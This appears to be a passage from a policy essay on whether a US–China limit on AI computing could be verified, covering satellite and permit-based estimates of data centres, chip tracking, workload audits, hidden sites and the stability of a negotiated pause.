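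Nobody measured s in any of these cases. Coe and Vaynman judged whether the trade-off was severe or mild from what officials wrote and said, mostly in American documents, and they knew how each negotiation had ended. Officials may well exaggerate the danger of inspection because they oppose a treaty for other reasons, or play it down because they want the treaty. A stronger test would estimate, before the outcome of a negotiation was known, what inspectors could learn from a particular set of sites.

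## 2022–2026: What the United States and China can see of each other's AI computing

How much inspectors could learn from a data centre depends partly on what their government already knows about it. The United States and China have no agreement to limit compute, so each relies on what the other publishes and on what it can photograph, buy or steal. Both have had more reason to look since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Buildings, chips and money are still easier to study in the United States than in China, though China is much less closed than the Soviet Union was. Chinese AI models, however, are easier to study than American ones.

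### American filings, permits and disputes

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its business in detail. In 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February, filed for such a sale. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a revised version of the filing, the company had taken 64 days to bring a second group of 110,000 Nvidia processors into use at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis. They drew 220 megawatts, and SpaceX expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 more. Its capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Even a figure that SpaceX deleted from an earlier draft came out. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that the first two groups of processors had cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build. (The missile factory at Votkinsk never had to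 issue a prospectus.)

Suppliers also reveal information about their customers. xAI rented gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, used Solaris's figures to work out that xAI accounted for 67 per cent of its 1,700-megawatt order book, or about 1,140 megawatts.

Local governments publish permits, often online. A data centre's backup generators pollute the air, so the owner usually needs an air permit, which lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group combines permits with satellite photographs to estimate a site's capacity. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found an air permit for Colossus 2 that covered 41 generators with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, as well as an appeal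 against the permit. A Memphis utility document from May 2025 showed that the older Colossus 1 was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and that another 150 had been requested.

Legal disputes also reveal information about US AI computing. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law, The Decoder reported, and SpaceX had to warn investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

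Outsiders can also catch American companies exaggerating. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts. American analysts exposed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles in much the same way, but their photographs were secret, while anyone can now buy satellite images.

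These sources are incomplete because permits vary from place to place and companies change their plans. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI listed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. If two specialist groups disagree this much about one site, a Chinese analyst reading the same sources will also make mistakes.

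### Chinese announcements, tenders and chips

In September 2026 analysts from SemiAnalysis toured Galaxy, a data centre campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. No American had toured a Soviet missile plant so informally. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owner plans up to 800 megawatts of computing equipment there and had delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year. It describes the customers only as two internet giants.

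The visit also allowed a check on a state announcement. A month earlier, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) had reported that the campus was complete and operating, with a planned capacity of 2,000 megawatts. Tan and colleagues found that most of it was still a building site. Cooling and other overheads might raise 800 megawatts to about 1,100, but not to 2,000, so the builder probably counted later phases too.

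Chinese companies disclose some of their plans, and journalists learn of others from leaks. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story with unnamed sources, reported that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, not to train new models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's hardware. It also assessed the delivery company Meituan's claim that it had trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. This evidence is detailed, but much of it depends on one company's word or on a source nobody can check.

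Chinese state bodies and state-owned firms also publish tenders. In July 2025 Bloomberg used tender documents, investment approvals and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen data centres in western China. But a tender only shows what a buyer wants, and Bloomberg could not establish that the buyers had obtained the chips.

Another approach is to estimate how many chips China makes. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of its two main models by the end of March 2026. The two estimates are fairly consistent, although both groups probably relied on much of the same evidence about factories and memory supplies.

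Production figures leave out smuggled chips. American court cases provide some evidence of these, but only of the smuggling that prosecutors detect. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Epoch AI tried to put a limit on the effect of smuggling high-bandwidth memory, a scarce chip component. It found that if Huawei obtained ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That calculation does not cover finished Nvidia chips that reach China illegally.

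American export controls also give Chinese firms a reason to hide their chips, since admitting to banned ones could expose their suppliers. Official Chinese totals are hard to check, partly because they are measured in different ways. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes 788 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, while Hanso (2025) quotes a national target of 300 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic.

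Outside estimates for whole countries are rough as well. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent, and a Rand estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Globaia's *The Build-out* used Epoch AI's database of large sites, in which only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia attributed the low count to what open sources can confirm, not to where companies are building.

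### Estimating Colossus 2 and Huawei Horinger

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and modern AI data centres produce so much that the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can identify the type of equipment in a satellite photograph, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. The analyst divides that estimate by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, then works out which chips are probably inside and how many that capacity would support.

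Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their total speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

Estimating Colossus 2's computing capacity hardly required the cooling method, because SpaceX had published the site's processor counts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts two groups of 110,000 processors and a planned group of 220,000, or 440,000 in total. The filing gave their power as 210, 220 and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI added 14 per cent to the sum of 830 megawatts for other computing equipment, which gives 946 megawatts. Each processor is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s.

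Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module containing two chips, so "110,000 GB200 processors" might have meant 220,000 chips. But 210 megawatts divided by 110,000 is about 1.9 kilowatts, roughly what one chip and its share of the server need, which suggests the figure counted single chips. The filing described the last 220,000 processors only as planned, so Epoch AI checked photographs from June 2026. It found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough turbines for about 900 megawatts, which suggested that SpaceX had carried out the plan.

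Huawei published no such counts for its data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began by examining the rooftops. They excluded one zone whose buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and estimated that four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reduced this estimate by about a quarter because only 76 per cent of racks in the area were reportedly in use.

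Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. In some satellite photographs the cooling fans had coloured ghosts, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording different colours. Cars were parked outside one building, and vapour hung over the towers of another. A local government notice in September reported that the builders of the fourth building had filed completion papers. The three buildings that appeared to be running had about 170 megawatts.

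The analysts then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | company's processor counts | cooling equipment seen from space |
| Computing power in use | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Chips | 440,000 Nvidia | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
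| Error | checks gave about 850 and 900 MW | 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents (90% range) |

As a general rule, Epoch AI says four fifths of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 that would mean a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, but the processor counts and the two checks make a much smaller error likely. Horinger's range is for computing rather than power, and its top is almost four times its bottom. The two ranges are therefore not strictly comparable, but the Chinese estimate is clearly the weaker one.

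American openness also improved the Chinese estimate, because the analysts could check their cooling method against a US permit. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in the permit. But the method can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. They had no permit for Horinger that would reveal a similar mistake.

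The uncertainty hardly affects which site appears bigger. Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2 at about 14 times the size of Horinger. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times the central estimate for Horinger and more than ten times the top of Horinger's range. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could tell from these estimates whether Horinger complied. This helps explain why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods of checking.

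Analysts can also measure only the sites they have found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

### Chips, workloads and customers

Cooling towers show how much heat a building can get rid of, but not which chips produce it. Each megawatt supports about 1,175 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but only about 475 at Horinger, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. If Huawei had filled the three working buildings at Horinger with smuggled Nvidia chips of the kind used at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is well above the top of the published range, yet the rooftops would look the same. There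 is no evidence that Huawei has done this, and it would have little reason to fill its flagship site with a competitor's product, but a government checking a limit would still have to consider the possibility.

Power use is also weak evidence of what the chips are computing. They may be training a new model or running an existing one for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a single site can divide its chips among many tasks and users, and it does not always run at full capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought it would be hard to identify a task from power consumption if a government was trying to disguise the task. If a treaty limited training but allowed ordinary use, DeepSeek's reported plan for its 160,000 chips would matter a great deal, but a photograph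 could not confirm it.

A photograph also can't show who the customer is. Epoch AI records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns. This gave Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, about 276,000 more H100-equivalents. In a satellite image from June, Epoch AI noted no major changes since February apart from some solar panels. Outsiders knew about the agreement only because the companies had disclosed it.

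American companies often announce deals to rent computing hardware. Epoch AI could tell from announcements alone who owned the hardware at each of seven American sites in the Stargate project, and that all seven would serve OpenAI. Other rental agreements stay secret, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Chinese developers also rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, and a count of buildings in China would miss those chips.

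### Open and closed model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their leading models secret. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can count its parameters, study its design, test it without the developer watching and measure how much compute it needs to answer a question. A Chinese researcher can usually study a leading American model only by sending it questions and reading what its developer publishes.

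Published models can also help outsiders check claims about compute. In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per fragment:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

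DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. To finish in that time, each chip would have had to do about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is plausible, so the report is at least internally consistent.

However, the weights do not show how many fragments the model trained on, so outsiders had to rely on DeepSeek's own figure. DeepSeek also left earlier research and experiments out of its total, and outsiders can infer little from one training run about how many chips a company owns. A developer that broke a limit on training could keep the resulting model private.

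Chinese readers can learn roughly how much AI the United States has and where, but not how it works, which is about what Soviet readers could learn about American weapons in the 1950s. China does not fit the Cold War pattern. Although it is the more closed society, it is giving away working copies of its AI products, while outsiders have trouble counting its chips.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release open models, since free models attract users. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how compute-efficient open models are gaining users while Chinese-made chips begin to run popular models and train new ones. But this kind of openness is easier to reverse than a free press or a securities law. Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed, and Beijing could tell the other companies to do the same.

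### What Washington does not know or will not publish

During the Cold War, the US government owned every American missile and knew how many it had, but most American AI chips belong to private companies, which rent them to one another under contracts that are often secret. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and size of very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can still question individual companies, read public filings and buy commercial satellite images, but they may not know how many AI chips the country has in total.

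This could cause trouble if the two countries ever exchanged declarations. If Washington left out a data centre by mistake and Chinese analysts found it in a county permit or a turbine supplier's accounts, they would have to decide whether the Americans had lied. American officials faced a similar problem with Soviet diplomats who did not know what their own military was building. Beijing may not have a full count of Chinese chips either, because a firm that has smuggled chips has reason to keep quiet about them at home as well as abroad.

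The US government also keeps some of its AI policy secret. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Neither Chinese officials nor American voters could look up how the government tests these models.

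## 2024–2026: US–China AI talks and proposals for checking limits on computing

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since 2024, but their public statements about them do not mention a limit on compute. The detailed plans for checking such a limit come from researchers, and neither government has adopted any of these plans.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they treated the meeting as a specialised discussion of AI risks, while China seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had protested against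 American technology restrictions. No second round followed under President Biden, although he and Xi Jinping agreed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had given no date and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

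In July the press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation (Quartz, 2026). Trade negotiators thus took over from diplomats and security officials, and they discussed AI in September at their eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade arrangement. An analysis from Fudan University had predicted that the change of negotiators would steer the talks towards export controls and the governance of models.

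Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The next exchange was due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same outline but used the term "artificial intelligence".

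On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

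Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

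It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but he mentioned no separate session in his reported remarks afterwards. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the leaders' conversation as the session.

Compute came up around the summit only as something the United States restricts. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy. The US controls restrict China without needing its consent. There is no public sign that either government has proposed a mutual limit, which would bind American companies too.

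### Declaring and counting chips

Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey of verification methods with a possible US–China agreement in mind. The simplest method needs no new technology. Each government declares its AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.

Inspectors can check a declared number of chips with a small random sample. If a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who check 60 positions at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. By contrast, the inspectors debated in the test ban negotiations would have had to search hundreds of square kilometres for a borehole.

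However, random checks cannot find chips that were never listed. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants in the world make advanced AI chips, so monitors could record what leaves each plant and compare the total with what governments declare. Monitors would also have to account for chips sold before monitoring began, including smuggled ones.

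This method can work in a closed society if the government lets inspectors in, but an open society is easier to check. Chinese analysts could check an American declaration against air permits and company accounts before any inspection. American analysts would have less to check a Chinese declaration against.

Counting chips reveals little about AI models, but monitors at a Chinese chip plant would learn how many working chips it produced and perhaps which parts were running short. The US government could use that information to decide what to restrict next. As long as the United States is trying to hold back China's chip industry, China has a strong reason to keep monitors out of its factories, even if it intends to comply with limits on computing.

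### Records from chips and networks

A chip could also report its own location. It would hold a secret digital key, and servers in known places would send it messages that only a holder of the key could answer. The response time would limit how far away the chip could be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answered within two milliseconds would be at most about 200 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. The owner could delay an answer to make the chip seem further away but could not make it seem closer, unless somebody extracted the key and put it in another device near the server.

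Location checks would work equally well in an open or a closed society, and they need to reveal only a chip's general location. But each government would have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips. American officials would be unlikely to trust a Huawei tracking device any more than China trusts Nvidia's chips.

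To check a limit on training, inspectors need to know what chips are used for as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a record of every job and show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, so an operator would need nearly eight months of unexplained time to train a similar model in secret. With the same 5 per cent unexplained, a site with 100,000 chips would have enough time in 23 days, so large sites need much more complete records than small ones.

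To check such a record, inspectors would pick part of a job, run it again from a saved copy and see whether the results matched. They would need the code, the data and the model's weights, which are an American AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the re-runs in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, but call this "a tall order".

Limiting the connections between chips would expose much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. Training across many groups would be impractical, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model. A link that carries a megabyte a second is plenty for text, but it would take more than 11 days to send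 one full update to a model with 500 billion parameters, which is a terabyte at two bytes per parameter.

As with the X-ray at Votkinsk, inspectors would see only what they needed. Both governments might accept this because inspectors would have access to the cables but not the code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which would weaken the check. If they shrank the update a hundredfold, it would take less than three hours to send, and inspectors would have to tighten the limit.

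A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip, which could save samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanged data with. The processor would sit inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But they say most of the methods they describe need years of research first, and until then inspectors would need more access to compensate.

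### Hidden sites and informants

A cheating government could hide its chips in undeclared buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about six megawatts, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and none would stand out on a satellite photograph or an electricity bill. If the sites can train a model together, a search for giant data centres will miss them.

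Searchers would therefore start with missing chips, suspicious purchases or secret intelligence, and then ask to visit a building. Such visits pose the greatest risk to the host, because the building may have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart note that a search of all medium-sized data centres would include some that run classified government networks. American officials had the same worry about missile plants in 1987.

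How easily a country could hide a data centre depends heavily on how open it is. A secret American data centre would need contractors, a grid connection and probably a local permit, and its neighbours could complain to a newspaper. It would be easier to hide on a military base. Chinese local governments also publish notices, but the authorities can take them down.

Whistleblowing depends even more on openness. An engineer who knows about a forbidden training run can reveal details that cameras can't record, such as its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. That seems too hopeful for China, where an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after an insider defected. In the United States, companies would suspect Chinese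 inspectors of using interviews to recruit spies or learn how the models worked.

### When China is the inspector

In most Cold War proposals, the open society wanted to inspect the closed one. Scher and Thiergart describe a short scenario that reverses these roles. An American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build far more capable ones and threatens war if they continue. To avoid war, Washington agrees to let China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. China has few chips, so the monitoring applies mostly to the United States. In return for accepting this unequal deal, China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains.

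Scher and Thiergart set this scenario in early 2026 and present it as one possible future, not a forecast. It has not happened, but the imbalance in chips is real. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent.

With those shares, a small percentage error in the American count would matter more than the same percentage error in the Chinese one. If 5 per cent of American compute went uncounted, the missing amount would equal almost a quarter of China's total. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for very thorough inspection of American sites, while American negotiators could settle for less in China.

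The Americans would probably resist inspections. Chinese analysts can already find most large American data centres without help, so they would want inspectors mainly to learn what happens inside, where American companies keep their secrets. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection is less dangerous for an open society holds for the location of a data centre but not for the weights of an unreleased model. China's developers might lose less from an inspection of their models, since they already publish many of them, but they would have more to fear from questions about where they got their chips.

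American law could also hinder inspections. When the United States joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, Congress required inspectors to have the owner's consent or a warrant before entering a private plant, and let the president refuse an inspection that threatened national security. AI companies would surely ask for the same protection. If a judge or the president blocked a visit, Chinese officials might conclude that the United States was hiding a violation, which is how American officials interpreted Soviet refusals.

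Chinese diplomats could fairly easily adopt the American Cold War argument that a country with nothing to hide should accept inspection. Americans could reply, as China's former ally the Soviet Union did, that inspection was a cover for espionage. The scenario is least convincing about why Washington would sign. Threatening nuclear war is a drastic way to obtain an inspection, and if a smaller threat would not be enough, one-sided inspection is unlikely.

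### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long a pause could last if the US and China agreed to stop improving their AI models. Gan assumes that a follower is six months behind a leader. Both stop training more capable models but keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more chips it has, and the less time it needs to reach the level where the leader stopped.

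If the follower began cheating at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because it had been making most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If it complied for two years before cheating, it would need less than six months, and the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

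Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a secret programme. The less time the leading country has, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, but neither country will accept monitoring whose burden exceeds what it gains from the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Most that each country would pay for |
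|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

After almost 19 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, so the agreement can no longer hold. The pause could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries could not begin it if monitoring cost twice as much.

The monitoring in the table is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A country that cheated would have a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would accept. Eisenhower's officials disagreed over a similar choice between reasonable deterrence and near certainty of detection.

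The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on some of them. Gan assumes that in an open race each country could expect half of the strategic control that goes to the winner, even though one of them starts behind. If the follower expected only 40 per cent, it would gain less from the pause and more from cheating, and by Gan's formula the agreement would last about three months. The model also includes only the money spent on monitoring, as Gan acknowledges, and leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn. Since the required monitoring rises over time, the host would have to expose more each month.

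The follower's catch-up time shrinks in the model only because data centres keep growing. If the treaty froze the number of chips as well as the training of new AI models, the catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months. In practice, better software would still shorten it.

Gan also finds that if the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. At the same costs, no agreement would then be possible even at the start. So a pause is easiest to enforce while China is short of chips, but China may also be least willing to accept one then. The Soviet Union rejected Johnson's freeze when it was far behind in missiles and accepted limits only after it had caught up.

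### What Americans and Chinese say they want

Scher and Thiergart say that checking many AI agreements is probably feasible, even soon, but only with great political will and cooperation from the countries under inspection. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a scheme called Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited sites. A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's basic example can support, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a cap on chips, or some other change to the terms.

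The Trump administration is willing to talk but has shown no interest in a treaty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, AsiaOne reports. Trump again opposed international rules on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

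There is a reasonable argument for this position, and Scher and Thiergart concede it: if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could regulate its own companies for a time without anyone else's agreement. But this would work only while the lead lasted, and it would reduce the danger only if the government did regulate them.

Others object, as Shearer and Dewey did about the Soviet Union, that restraint would favour China because China could cheat in secret and the United States could not. This is a serious objection to a limit on training, which leaves few outward signs. It is weaker against a limit on very large data centres, because analysts can find them in both countries and China would have trouble filling secret ones with chips during a shortage. The objection also overlooks how much American companies and officials now keep secret.

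Chinese officials publicly support international rules more than American officials do. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But Wang did not mention inspectors, and neither did Xi or Guo in their reported remarks. Beijing risks little by asking for rules while Washington refuses them, much as each superpower once proposed disarmament plans that it expected the other to reject. China has also long kept the size of its nuclear arsenal secret, partly on the ground that a smaller force needs the protection, and it could make the same argument about a smaller stock of chips.

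Chinese commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would keep tightening its controls (Asia Times, 2026). Some Chinese scholars think a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and would rather start with shared terminology, methods for testing safety, and joint exercises. They also worry that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is a good argument for the incident channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that he saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

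None of these Chinese views amounts to the old Soviet position that inspection without disarmament is espionage. Nobody has yet publicly asked Beijing to admit inspectors, so its answer is unknown.

### Ownership, speed and concealment

The 1972 freeze on missile launchers is an attractive precedent for a limit on AI chips because satellites could check it, but it is an imperfect one. Each superpower owned its launchers and kept them on its own land or in its own submarines, whereas AI chips often have private owners who rent them to foreign customers. A limit that counted only the chips on a country's territory would miss those that its developers rent abroad. Counting chips by user would require companies to disclose their customers, some of them in countries that had not signed the treaty.

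Launchers also changed slowly. An analyst who missed a new silo in one photograph would probably see it in the next, whereas SpaceX needed about two months to bring its second group of processors at Colossus 2 into use. Chips' computing per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, the hidden site that needs six megawatts today would need about one and a half in three years. Negotiators would have to revise a treaty limit on megawatts or numbers of chips constantly, and the launcher freeze took two and a half years to negotiate.

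AI could make verification less reliable by helping a country deceive the inspectors' equipment. Cold War inspectors did not face this problem, because missiles could not help to defeat the X-ray machine used to inspect them. Security experts now design defences against operations by about 1,000 skilled people with a budget of up to a billion dollars, which very few governments can mount. Scher and Thiergart warn that with human-level AI, such an operation might have the equivalent of 100,000 experts looking for ways to deceive a sensor. Inspectors could use AI too, but they could not quickly replace secure hardware already fitted to millions of chips.

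The test ban is a closer match in one respect, since a small training run, like a small underground explosion, may be impossible to detect from outside. But a suspicious tremor gave inspectors somewhere to look. Secret training produces no such signal, so a yearly quota of inspections would be of little use without informants or a count of missing chips.

The closest parallel to AI computing for concealment is biological weapons work, which is also easy to pass off as ordinary business. But a laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single sample, while advanced chips can be made only in a few very expensive factories. This is the best reason to think that a limit on compute would be easier to check than the biological weapons ban, provided monitors can watch all the factories. Most advanced chips now come from Taiwan, but American export controls have given China a strong reason to build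 more plants of its own, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to do so. The more chips China makes at home, the more any agreement will depend on Beijing letting foreigners into the plants.
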